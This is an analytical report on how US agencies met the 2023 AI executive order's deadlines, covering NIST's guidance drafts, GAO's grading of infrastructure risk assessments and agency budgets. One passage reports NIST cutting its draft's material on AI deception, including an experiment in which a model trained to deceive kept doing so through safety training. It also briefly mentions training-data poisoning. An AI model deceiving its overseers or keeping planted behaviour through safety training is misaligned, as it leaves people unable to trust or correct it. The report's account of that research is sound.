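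The institute had received comments from more than 70 experts when it published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the changes. A new appendix describes existing ways to measure misuse risk, and two long appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. The draft gives more weight to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already available, and offers more to developers who release their models openly. A new footnote acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, which partly meets SIIA's request. The last appendix starts on page 47, compared with page 19 in the first draft.

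Groups with different aims thought the revision had improved the guidelines. The AI Alliance, an industry group that favors open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback. Both groups had an interest in claiming influence, but anyone can check the new appendices.

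Publishing a draft was probably better for quality than issuing a final text on the same date. If NIST had called the July version final, it would have met the order's wording more fully, but with a weaker document. Developers could use a draft almost as easily as a final one because NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

But leaving NIST's guidance as a draft caused problems elsewhere. In September 2024, Commerce's proposed reporting rule still relied on the order's provisional list of dangers, which was meant to serve only until NIST's guidance existed, and asked companies for the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run. Without common guidance, the government would have had trouble comparing companies' results.

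The administration appears to have regarded the work as unfinished. The White House listed the guidelines as complete in July, but Biden's October national security memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on how developers should test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models, which is nearly the same task.

The second draft came out five days before Trump revoked the order, and comments were open until 15 March. Another order, issued the same month as the revocation, required officials to review every action taken under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) lists newer guidelines numbered 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but does not mention 800-1. The deadline explains why the guidelines were a draft in July 2024, but the change of administration is a more likely reason why no final version followed.

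For the testing environments, NIST released Dioptra, a free software package that measures how far particular attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Miller treats Dioptra as NIST's response to that part of the task. It was a working tool delivered on the due date, but it covers only one kind of test. The National Science Foundation, the order's named partner on the task, had progressed only as far as an initiative to help researchers design and plan testbeds, facilities for running controlled tests.

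### Work that the public could not easily inspect

The order required Commerce to give OMB and the national security adviser a report on ways to label, detect and trace AI-generated content. When the White House announced that NIST had submitted the report, it described the contents only as "tools and techniques to reduce the risks from synthetic content". That description is too brief for readers to tell whether the report covered the six topics the order specified.

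The order never required Commerce to publish the report for the White House. But on 29 April, two months before the report was due, NIST published a draft for comment on technical approaches to the same problem. Readers could see much of NIST's thinking in the draft, which NIST described as complementary to the report, according to Stanford's tracker.

The deadline for Commerce's follow-up guidance depended on when it submitted the report, and the White House did not give that date. The guidance was due on 23 December 2024 if Commerce submitted the report on its due date, or on 22 January 2025 if it submitted the report on the day of the White House announcement. Trump revoked the order between those dates, on 20 January 2025.

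OMB's instructions to agencies were due after that guidance, so they could not have been overdue when the order ended unless Commerce had finished its part far ahead of schedule. The schedule's weakness was that a delay at one step pushed back every later deadline without making anyone late. Changes to the government's purchasing rules came last, and the responsible council only had to "consider" them, with no deadline.

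The Energy Department's task had the most ambitious subject and one of the vaguest requirements. Within 270 days, the department had to develop a plan for its AI evaluation tools and testbeds and carry it out as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The department also had to develop guardrails against those threats. It could meet the first part of the task with a plan alone, and the budget clause weakened its obligation to carry the plan out.

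In July the White House reported that the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and tools and was using the testbeds to evaluate models. The statement mentions risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security, but not the plan or the guardrails. It also does not specify whether separate tools existed for each threat. Stanford had stopped updating its tracker by July.

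Secrecy could plausibly explain the thin description. The Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and a detailed account of how it tests whether a model can help build a weapon could help someone trying to build one. The order also directed the department to use "existing solutions" where possible, and the word "expanded" suggests that some of the testbeds were already running. The deadline may have had little effect on the work or on how much the government disclosed about it.

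### How openly the gaps were reported

Most of these gaps were visible in the individual entries of the White House fact sheets. In January 2024 the White House wrote that Commerce had proposed a draft rule for cloud companies, and explained what the rule would do "if finalized as proposed". In July it wrote that the AI Safety Institute had "released for public comment" its guidelines and that NIST had "submitted" its report. These descriptions were accurate, and the main exception was the survey of developers.

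The summaries at the top of the fact sheets were much less careful and listed every item as completed. Axios repeated the July summary, although its own list of milestones described the misuse guidelines as out for comment.

The verbs in the order influenced what agencies produced at least as much as any later decision to do less. The Treasury Department had 150 days to "issue a public report" on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and it published one on 27 March 2024, a day early. Where the order required an agency to submit or propose something, the agency usually did only that by the due date. The Labor Department's principles for employers are an exception, since the order required their publication and they probably came out late. But if the drafters had wanted a final cloud rule or a published report on AI-generated content, they could have required one and set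 a later deadline.

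## What did the technical reports contain?

Five public documents from the order's first nine months are long enough for readers to judge their content. NIST wrote a guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1) and a guide to developing AI models securely (SP 800-218A). Its parent, the Commerce Department, reported on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The Treasury Department reported on AI and cybersecurity in finance, and OMB issued a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI (M-24-10).

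| Document | Days allowed | Outside input | What the writers built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | 270 | 34 days of comments on a full draft | NIST's general AI risk framework, a public working group, published research |
| SP 800-218A | 270 | 34 days of comments on a full draft | NIST's secure software framework |
| Report on open model weights | 270 | 30 days of comments on a list of questions | Comments and published research |
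| Treasury report | 150 | 42 interviews, no public draft | Interviews and existing financial rules |
| M-24-10 | 150 | About five weeks of comments on a full draft | The order's own list of required contents |

Agencies that invited public comments allowed about a month for them, whether the deadline for the report was 150 days or 270.

AI 600-1 is the best of the five for studying the effect of time because its draft and final versions have the same structure, so a reader can compare them line by line.

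### How NIST wrote the generative AI guide

NIST released a draft of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 26 July, the due date. The subtitle distinguishes both versions from the general framework that NIST published in January 2023.

That framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a desired outcome, such as an organization keeping an inventory of its AI systems. A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. The writers therefore started with an outline. They had to identify the risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggest what to do about them under each subcategory. Both versions cover 49 of the 72 subcategories.

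NIST also had a head start on the content, because it had set up a public working group on generative AI in the summer of 2023, before Biden signed the order. The group had more than 2,500 members, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*. NIST based the draft on the group's work and the responses to its request for information.

The working group also influenced what the guide left out. NIST limited the guide to four topics: governance, testing before release, the disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where content came from and whether anyone has altered it). Most of the suggested actions concern those four. In the final version, NIST wrote that it might add the missing subcategories later.

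Comments closed on 2 June, and NIST's editorial board approved the final text on 25 July, one day before the deadline. NIST therefore had 53 days to read the comments, rewrite the guide and get it through review.

### What changed between April and July

Both versions list 12 risks. They include help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of privacy, bias, copyright infringement, environmental damage, and confabulation, NIST's word for false statements that a model presents with confidence. Between versions, NIST renamed several risks and moved hate speech from one category to another.

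The number of suggested actions fell by more than half.

| Function | Subject | April draft | July final | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, contracts | 122 | 58 | 52% |
| Map | Context of use and likely harms | 79 | 39 | 51% |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring | 191 | 72 | 62% |
| Manage | Responding to risks and incidents | 74 | 43 | 42% |
| Total | | 466 | 212 | 55% |

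Much of what NIST cut was repetition. Eight actions in the draft's Govern tables involved defining or updating an organization's rules on acceptable use, and three remain in the final version. Many other cut actions applied content provenance to subjects where it made little sense, such as one that recommended tracking a system's response time and throughput "related to content provenance". Seven draft actions mentioned blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger, as a way to record where content came from. The final actions don't mention it, and a typical replacement recommends methods to trace the origin of digital content.

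NIST also corrected substantive mistakes. In the draft, it described confabulation as "not an inherent flaw of language models" but a result of training them to predict the next word. That distinction is hard to follow, because predicting the next word is how such models work. In the final version, NIST called confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". The draft also defined generative AI, for the purposes of the guide, as dual-use foundation models. Taken literally, this would have excluded most of the smaller systems that companies use, and NIST removed the words "dual-use".

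The passage on weapons became more careful. In April NIST wrote that the current generation of language models could not plan a biological attack. In July it wrote that models had given "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine, and limited this claim to the models available at the time of the studies. Claims about AI's abilities go out of date quickly, so the July wording has aged better.

The final was not just a shorter draft. NIST added actions on the most serious dangers, including:

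- a plan, made before developing a highly capable model, for testing whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks
- a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk
- protection for whistleblowers who report a serious danger to public safety
- the involvement of national security professionals where a system may raise such risks

Other changes made the advice weaker.

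| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on AI systems | "independent audits or assessments" | "independent evaluations or assessments" |
| Telling people they are using AI | "Disclose use of GAI to end users" | "Consider disclosing use of GAI to end users in relevant contexts" |
| Weapons information in training data | Policies for ensuring that the data does not include it | "reasonable measures" to review the data, with removal "where appropriate" |

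In the first change, NIST replaced "audit" with "evaluate", "test", "monitor" or "check" throughout the document. The only use left in the action tables refers to software tools for tracing AI-generated data. NIST also dropped an action on keeping risk managers independent of the people they oversee. In an audit, someone independent normally compares an organization's conduct with a fixed standard. No such standard existed for generative AI, which is a fair reason to avoid the word. Companies also had an interest in avoiding it, and the two texts alone don't show which reason mattered more.

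The most significant loss was the material on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The draft's section on the risks of people and AI working together covered AI systems' misaligned goals and deceptive behavior. It described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to deceive and standard safety techniques failed to correct it. The final version removes both subjects from its definition of those risks, although it still discusses people being misled by chatbots. NIST explained that it had included only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. But the experiment it removed was partial evidence, since it showed that deception can survive safety training, though not that models become deceptive on their own. The AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, later dropped deception from a similar list.

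### What NIST missed

The April draft shows signs of hurry. The cover has a placeholder instead of a web link. NIST promises keywords for each action, but the tables have none. About a quarter of the actions are not linked to any of the 12 risks, and a few are linked to "Unknowns", which is not on the list. One action asks organizations to identify teams "to evaluate or other structured human feedback outcomes". Headings in the appendix are lettered incorrectly.

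NIST fixed most of this by July, and every action in the final version is linked to at least one risk. But some errors remained, and NIST introduced others. The draft recommended RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of test prompts. In July NIST stopped using "toxicity" as a category, and the recommendation became "Real Hateful or Harmful Prompts". No established test has that name, so a reader would have trouble finding the one NIST meant. Someone seems to have replaced the word throughout the document without noticing that it was part of a name.

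Another error was in both versions, despite five weeks of public comments and nearly eight weeks of revision. NIST wrote that the carbon released by training one model could match that of 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco, and linked to a 2019 paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum. Their figure was for an automated search through many candidate designs. They estimated that one ordinary training run of a similar model emitted less than one passenger's share of such a flight. Today's much larger models may well reach NIST's figure, but the paper did not show this.

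NIST also recommended Dioptra, its own testing software, for evaluating seven of the 12 risks, including confabulation and weapons information. Dioptra measures only resistance to attacks, which is a small part of what those seven risks involve.

### Priorities and testable advice

NIST's April draft listed 466 possible actions, and organizations needed to know where to start. NIST marked 33 of the 49 subcategories as "foundational" and called these the minimum set of actions to take, but they contained 316 actions, two-thirds of the total and more than the entire final version. NIST also made some odd choices, such as leaving out the subcategory on security and resilience, which included testing whether attackers could manipulate a model through its inputs.

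NIST removed the marking in July and did not replace it. The 12 risks are listed alphabetically. NIST had asked commenters whether to group them, and a footnote offers one way to do so, drawing on an international scientific report that the British government published in May, after NIST's draft. The extra time let NIST use that report, but the grouping does not rank the risks. NIST left each organization to decide which actions applied to it, based on its circumstances and how much risk it would accept.

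Letting organizations choose among 212 actions is reasonable for a voluntary guide, because a hospital and a software company face different dangers. It is less helpful to small organizations with no AI specialists, which probably need the guide most and are least able to choose.

Some of the actions are easy to check. NIST recommended that the red team testing a model not be directly involved in developing it, which an outsider could confirm from a list of names. It also listed basic details for incident reports, such as the date, the system and the people affected. For methods of labeling AI-generated content, it recommended measuring how often they wrongly flag human work or miss AI work.

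Many of the other actions are so vague that an organization could hardly fail to complete them. A single meeting could satisfy "Include relevant AI Actors in the GAI system risk identification process." NIST advised evaluating claims about a model's abilities with "empirically validated methods" but named no such methods for most of the 12 risks. None of the 212 actions contains a numerical threshold. Where thresholds matter, as in the decision to release a system, NIST advised organizations to set their own. An outsider could therefore check whether a company had followed a procedure, but usually could not check whether its system was safe.

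Deleting duplicates shortened the list and made the guide easier to use, but the remaining actions are about as hard to test as they were in April.

### Did the cut correct haste or lose detail?

The revision mostly corrected problems caused by haste. NIST asked in the notes at the front of the April draft whether it could combine or condense some of the actions, so its staff already suspected there were too many. If the order had set a 180-day deadline for this task, the version with 466 actions, the blockchain advice and the confused account of confabulation might have been the final one.

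In July, NIST dropped only one subcategory, on procedures for identifying and tracking new risks, and added one on transparent policies. It also wrote new actions and cited research from May and June. If it had simply run out of time, it would probably have dropped whole subjects. The weaker wording on audits and disclosure looks like a choice about how much to ask of companies, and NIST explained its decision to remove deception. More time might not have changed either decision.

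The deadline probably explains the remaining mistakes. The text was approved 53 days after comments closed. Nobody seems to have checked the final version against its references, and the public had no second draft to correct. A second round of comments might have caught the misnamed test, and critics could have objected to the removal of audits and deception from the text before it became final.

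### The other four documents

The secure-development guide, SP 800-218A, had the same schedule as AI 600-1. JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) explains that it is a companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The framework lists practices for producers of any software, such as protecting code from tampering and fixing vulnerabilities. NIST added tasks specific to AI, including protecting model weights and checking training data for poisoning, in which an attacker plants data to corrupt a model. The guide does not cover the security of AI systems once they are in use.

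NIST ranked each task in its secure-development guide as high, medium or low priority, so it could set priorities under the same deadline as AI 600-1 when the subject allowed it. The guide could draw on information security, which AI 600-1 calls "a mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices". There was no comparable agreement on how to weigh copyright infringement against biological weapons.

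The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of Commerce, wrote the report on open model weights. Developers who publish weights let anyone study, adapt and run a model, but cannot take it back if it proves dangerous. In late February 2024, NTIA opened a long list of questions to public comment for 30 days, and it received more than 300 responses. It did not publish a draft, so commenters did not see its reasoning until the report was final. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restricting open models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

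NTIA did not settle what level of danger would justify restricting open models. The answer depended on how much those models add to what people can already do with other tools, and researchers had little evidence on that in 2024. A firmer recommendation in either direction would have been easier to act on but, without that evidence, harder to defend. Extending the short deadline by a few months would not have produced the evidence.

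The Treasury had 150 days to write its report and relied on 42 interviews, mainly with financial firms and technology companies. It found a growing gap between large banks, which can build their own AI systems, and small ones, which depend more on suppliers. Small banks also have less data, including fewer records of past fraud for training AI systems. The Treasury recommended better sharing of fraud data, a common vocabulary for AI and closer coordination among regulators, but imposed no new requirements.

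Interviews suit a fast project and can reveal problems that statistics do not yet cover, but they are weaker evidence of how common those problems are. The firms also had reasons to favor certain conclusions, such as that regulators should clarify existing rules rather than add new ones. The Treasury did not measure how often criminals used AI against banks or how well AI defenses worked, so the report is more useful as a list of concerns than as an estimate of the risk.

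M-24-10 is the most specific of the five, although OMB had only 150 days to produce it. It required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. For AI that affects people's rights or safety, agencies had to follow minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. These practices included assessing the system's likely impact, testing it in realistic conditions and monitoring it afterwards. Agencies could seek extensions, and chief AI officers could waive particular practices. The memorandum did not cover national security systems.

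It is easy to check whether an agency has a chief AI officer, but harder to judge whether it has met the testing requirement, because OMB did not set how accurate or fair a system had to be and gave agencies considerable discretion over which systems counted as affecting rights or safety. The memorandum is clearer than NIST's guides mainly because OMB can give agencies orders, while NIST could only make suggestions to companies. OMB had published its draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so much of the drafting came before the 150 days began. GAO's finding that the memorandum included all nine required matters is therefore weak evidence of what an agency can write from scratch in five months.

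### Existing knowledge, little new measurement

All five documents mostly organized existing knowledge. NIST extended two of its frameworks, NTIA and the Treasury gathered views and previously published research, and OMB turned the order's list into instructions. None reported a new experiment on an AI system. This made the deadlines achievable but limited what the documents could settle.

A longer deadline would have helped with the editing, because NIST could have run a second round of comments on AI 600-1 and NTIA could have published a draft. Each step would perhaps have taken three to six months, based on the time NIST needed for one round.

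Developing new measurements would have taken much longer. In both versions of AI 600-1, NIST described the science of measuring AI risks as generally immature. It warned that laboratory tests may not predict how a system behaves in ordinary use, and that a good score on an exam designed for people does not show that a system is reliable in the subject it tests. To replace the phrase "empirically validated methods" with a list of such methods, researchers would first have had to develop tests for each risk and compare the results with what happened in practice.

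NIST did start some of this work. Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI* (2024) reports that NIST launched NIST GenAI, a platform for evaluating generative AI, on the day it published the draft. The final guide was due less than three months later, too soon to include much from the platform. The order had asked only for an initiative on benchmarks. A deadline of 18 months might have produced better tests, but companies would have had no federal guide to generative AI in the meantime. The alternative was to publish on time and commit to a revised edition once results were available. NIST promised updates in the final version, but the order did not set a date for one.

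## What did auditors find in risk assessments written in 90 days?

The 2023 order gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure one of its hardest analytical tasks and one of its shortest deadlines. They had 90 days to assess how AI could expose the country's power grids, banks, hospitals and dams to failures or attacks, and what could reduce those risks. They were then supposed to repeat the assessment every year.

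Nine agencies sent Homeland Security 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors that federal policy treats as critical and a separate one for election systems. Each agency is responsible for one or more sectors. The Environmental Protection Agency covers water, for example, and the Treasury covers finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of Homeland Security, coordinated the exercise and wrote the template that most agencies followed. It was also responsible for nine of the assessments, including those for chemicals, communications, dams and nuclear reactors.

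GAO obtained all 17 unpublished assessments and graded them against a single standard in a December 2024 report (GAO-25-107435). No outside body examined the content of any other deliverable under the order as closely.

### Six activities, 17 assessments

GAO drew its standard from existing federal guidance, including a NIST guide to risk assessment from 2012 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It checked the result with outside experts, some of them at Homeland Security. By this standard, an agency assessing AI risks should do six things:

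1. Document its method, including the purpose, scope, sources and assumptions.
2. Identify how the sector uses AI or might use it.
3. Identify the potential risks, recording four factors: the threats, the weaknesses they could exploit, the likelihood that they would succeed and the harm they would cause.
4. Evaluate the level of risk, which means measuring likelihood and harm together.
5. Identify mitigation strategies, or ways to reduce the risks.
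6. Map the strategies to the risks, so that a reader can see which measure is meant to deal with which danger.

An assessment "fully addressed" an activity if it covered every element and "partially addressed" it if it covered at least one.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
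| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified mitigation strategies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Mapped strategies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies were good at listing uses of AI and safeguards against its risks. One described how its sector already used AI to keep infrastructure safe and might later use it for surveillance. Another proposed backup systems and kill switches in case an attacker compromised an AI system. The agencies were much worse at connecting the items they listed. One referred to multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but never named them.

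Much of the weakness in the bottom half of the grades comes from a single omission, since only one of the 17 assessments gave the likelihood of any risk. That was enough to keep an agency from getting full marks for identifying risks, and it made evaluating the level of risk impossible. GAO's summary also blamed the missing risk levels for the poor mapping of safeguards to threats, but the body of the report called them only a contributing factor. The more cautious version is easier to believe, because an agency can write down which safeguard addresses which threat without knowing how probable the threat is.

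GAO graded whether each element was present, not whether it was right, so an agency could have received the same credit for a far-fetched threat as for a realistic one. The order also did not mention likelihood. It called for agencies to assess potential risks and consider ways to reduce them, and most of the 17 did roughly that.

GAO did not name the sectors behind particular findings, but the totals it published for each sector allow a few inferences. Fourteen assessments earned full marks on three of the six activities, and the other three earned them on two. The weakest, for government facilities, failed to address four activities. Only one assessment identified no risks and only one identified no mitigation strategies, so the totals imply that both failures were in the government facilities assessment. It described only its method and the uses of AI.

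CISA's nine assessments received identical grades on five of the six activities. On the sixth, mapping, four earned partial credit and five earned none. One would expect this uniformity from a single agency filling in its own template nine times in a few weeks.

### Why likelihood matters

An example with invented numbers shows what an agency loses by leaving out likelihood. Suppose a water utility faces two risks. An attacker could manipulate the AI system that controls water treatment, causing $100 million of damage, or criminals could use AI-written emails to trick staff and break into the billing system, causing $2 million of damage. Judged by harm alone, the water treatment risk is 50 times as important.

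Multiplying the harm by the chance that it happens in a given year gives the expected annual loss, and the order can change.

| Risk | Harm | Chance per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing system | $2 million | 20% | $400,000 |
| Treatment plant, if an attack is very unlikely | $100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| Treatment plant, if an attack is less unlikely | $100 million | 2% | $2 million |

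The billing system takes priority over the plant unless the chance of an attack on the plant is above 0.4 percent. A description of the two threats is not enough to tell whether the chance is above that threshold.

The choice of safeguards depends on the same number. If a measure costing $150,000 a year would halve either risk, it is worth buying for the billing system, where it would save $200,000 a year. For the treatment plant, it would save either $50,000 or $1 million a year.

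Officials can reasonably give disasters more weight than their expected loss implies. They also don't need exact percentages, since a scale from "rare" to "frequent" would separate many cases. But an agency with no estimate of likelihood can rank its risks only by how bad they sound.

Homeland Security had the same problem when it was supposed to look across sectors, because the assessments gave it no common measure for comparing a danger to dams with a danger to hospitals. They were more useful as an inventory. CISA analyzed them together, and the department drew on that analysis for the safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure owners on 26 April 2024, a day before the deadline. The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, most often for monitoring operations, improving performance and automating routine tasks, and reported that their sectors had mainly adopted AI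 for work that was already partly automated. Officials had this information within six months of the order.

### Three causes, and how they connect

GAO reported three reasons for the gaps. The agencies said that the 90-day deadline was a significant challenge. Most also said that AI was changing too quickly and that there was too little data on how their sectors used it and what had gone wrong. The third reason was that Homeland Security's guidance was incomplete, which the auditors could confirm by reading it.

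The third reason is partly a result of the first. CISA held a workshop for the sector agencies one week after Biden signed the order. A template dated November and a guide to risk categories dated December followed. The guide sorted AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or running of those systems. Once the agencies had both documents, they had four to eight weeks left.

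The template had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the mitigation strategies. It did not ask agencies to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or map strategies to risks. On the three activities that the template covered, 15, 17 and 16 of the assessments earned full marks. No assessment earned full marks on any of the three that it covered incompletely or not at all. Most agencies said they had followed the template, and they seem to have done little beyond what it asked.

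The order's schedule made this outcome likely. It set no separate deadline for guidance, so the weeks CISA spent on the template counted against the agencies' 90 days. A careful template would have arrived too late to use. The order could have given CISA 60 days to write one and the agencies 90 more to apply it, which would have delayed the assessments by two months.

The shortage of data may also have influenced the template. CISA officials told the auditors that there was little historical data within the sectors, so they had concentrated on identifying uses of AI and their risks. In late 2023 there was no record of attacks on AI systems in dams comparable to the fire records that insurers use to estimate the chance of a house fire. CISA may have seen little point in asking for numbers that nobody could supply, though GAO does not report that it gave this reason.

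Agencies consulted industry despite the deadline. Each sector has at least one coordinating council, a private body that represents its companies, and 17 of the 18 councils the auditors surveyed said their agency had asked for their views on AI risks. *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) quoted CISA as grateful for industry's help "in light of the quick timelines". In *Telecom sector leader sees strong collaboration in CISA work* (Mitchell, 2024), Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, praised the agency's openness and credited the relationship the two sides had spent years building. He had an interest in staying on good terms with CISA, but his explanation is plausible. As with NIST's working group on generative AI, preparation from before the order made up for some of the missing time.

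### Would more time have helped?

The best evidence is that CISA held two more workshops in July 2024 and issued a revised template in August, more than nine months after the order. In the new version, CISA asked agencies to map mitigation strategies to specific uses of AI and to describe threats, weaknesses and consequences in more detail. It also covered ways to express risks as percentages or rankings. Yet GAO found it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November 2024 Homeland Security published a separate framework on who is responsible for AI in infrastructure. CISA officials said it addressed the level of impact but not the likelihood.

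Extra time therefore fixed only some of the problems. Prompting agencies to match safeguards with risks takes only another column in the template, which CISA probably left out of the first version because it was in a hurry. Estimating the likelihood of new kinds of attack requires either data or an agreed method for making judgments without data, and nine more months did not produce a method that satisfied the auditors.

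The short deadline is also a poor excuse for overlooking likelihood. Risk assessors had combined likelihood with harm for decades, and NIST's guide was 11 years old. One of the 17 assessments included likelihood, so an agency could at least attempt it in 90 days.

CISA had also been slow with guidance before the order, when it had no 90-day limit. In an earlier audit, GAO-23-105806, GAO found that the agency was still updating its 2013 national infrastructure plan and its templates for sector documents, and had set no timetable for finishing. Officials for a majority of the sectors said that more guidance and better coordination would help them. The order's deadline at least produced a template, though an incomplete one.

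Agencies also have a reason to blame the deadline, because the president set it and a weak method would be their own responsibility. The auditors reported the complaint about time but endorsed it less strongly than the criticism of the guidance. Their only recommendation was for Homeland Security to improve its guidance and template quickly and share them with every sector agency. They did not suggest longer deadlines. The complaint is still believable, since the agencies had to learn what AI their sectors used, consult industry and write the assessments in under three months, with holidays in the middle.

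At least one agency treated its first assessment as provisional. The Department of Energy (DOE) released a summary of its assessment on 29 April 2024, covering ten broad sets of AI applications and four kinds of risk. Three of the four resemble CISA's categories, and the fourth is compromise of the AI software supply chain. DOE (2024) called the assessment "interim" and promised listening sessions over the summer and an updated version by the end of the year. Publishing a rough version early and setting a date for a better one is a sensible response to a short deadline, but only if the agency writes the second version.

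All nine agencies had the same 90 days, so there is no group with 180 days or a year to compare them with. CISA's slow progress after January 2024 may also reflect other work, since the agency had no new deadline as strict as the first. The deadline probably explains the thin template and the poor mapping, but much less of the failure to estimate likelihood.

### The second round

The order also required agencies to submit new assessments by the end of January 2025, with a year's notice, a better template and the first round to build on. If GAO had graded those as well, comparing the two rounds would have given a rough idea of how much the extra time helped.

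Homeland Security agreed with the recommendation in a letter of 2 December 2024. It promised further guidance, including scoring for likelihood, but expected to finish it on 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. The department said it would keep discussing the material with agencies before then, but they were still on course to write their assessments before the instructions were complete, as they had in the first round.

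Trump revoked the order days before the second deadline, ending the annual requirement. There appears to be no public record of any agency submitting a second AI assessment. The law firm McGlinchey notes that the Environmental Protection Agency issued a risk assessment and plan for the water sector in January 2025, but this was a general document, not the AI assessment.

Two months later, in March 2025, another order stopped what remained of the process. It required officials to review NSM-22, a 2024 national security memorandum on infrastructure, among other policies. Homeland Security told GAO that it had paused work under the memorandum and that agencies could not develop any sector risk assessments until the review ended. That reasoning is open to question, because agencies had completed the first AI assessments three months before NSM-22 existed, and a 2021 defense law separately requires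 them to assess risks to their sectors.

As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and Homeland Security had moved its estimated completion date to 31 March 2027, two years later than its first estimate. The department says CISA will return to the sector agencies once it receives new instructions.

Agencies might also get less help from industry in a future round of assessments. According to *Critical Infrastructure*, a March 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration eliminated the legal framework for confidential discussions between government and infrastructure companies in 2025. Agencies had relied on such contacts for their first assessments, and companies are less likely to describe their weaknesses if competitors or attackers might read about them.

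AI does not seem to be a priority for CISA, the agency that would have to restart the work. CISA published a new strategic plan in October 2026 that mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). In a 2024 press release, the agency had counted the first set of annual AI risk assessments among its "major milestones".

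## Did the agencies have the staff and money?

An agency that hands in thin work after 90 days may have lacked time, staff, or both. The 2023 order could not appropriate money, so agencies began the work with their existing budgets and staff. Axios (2024) reported in January that agencies were short of both and that NIST had the heaviest load. NIST is therefore the best place to test whether money limited the work more than time did.

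### What NIST had in 2024

NIST's work under the order included the generative AI guide, the testing guidelines and a draft plan for international AI standards. The agency had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024).

Very little of NIST's staff and money was for AI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) puts the existing AI research, standards and testing program at 28 positions and $35 million, about 1 percent of the positions in NIST's research account. More people than that worked on the executive order's tasks, because the secure-development guide was part of NIST's much larger cybersecurity work.

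NIST wrote its 2024 budget request before Biden signed the order and asked for only $5 million in new money for AI research. Congress settled the 2024 budget in March, more than five months into the fiscal year and after the order's 90-day and 120-day deadlines had passed.

| NIST funding, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | −4% |
| Building maintenance and repair | 130.0 | 87.8 | −32% |
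| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0% |
| Earmarks (projects chosen by members of Congress) | 394.8 | 303.0 | −23% |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −10% |

The 10 percent fall in NIST's total funding overstates the harm to the AI work, because more than half of it came from earmarks, which NIST passes on to outside projects. The research budget, which pays for AI, fell by about 4 percent. A House Democratic aide told FedScoop that Congress had never cut that account before, while a Senate Republican aide pointed out that the cut followed a large increase.

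The AI Safety Institute, which had to write the testing guidelines, had no budget of its own when the Commerce Department announced it in November 2023. Four senators asked for an additional $10 million. The technology trade group TechNet told Axios that the sum was "inadequate", and Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, called it "a reasonable start". Congress then allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute but did not provide additional money. Szakal (2024) told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that the $10 million came out of NIST's research budget, which had shrunk. By late May, NIST was spending $6 million on the institute.

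IFP, a think tank, estimated in 2026 that the institute's successor would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. In 2024, the institute had well under half of the lower figure. The comparison is imperfect because the successor's tasks differ from those in the 2023 order and IFP was arguing for a bigger budget.

The institute was also still hiring. NIST named the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, about three months before the testing guidelines were due. Fortune (2025) reported in February that most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal jobs. So most had probably joined after the first 90 days of the order, and some after the first draft of the guidelines.

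### New money could not arrive in time

Most of the order's tasks were due before agencies could get new money for them. In March 2024, in the first budget request to take account of the order, NIST asked Congress for another $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI, which would have more than doubled the program. But the request was for fiscal 2025, which began on 1 October 2024, two months after the 270-day tasks were due and four weeks before the 365-day ones.

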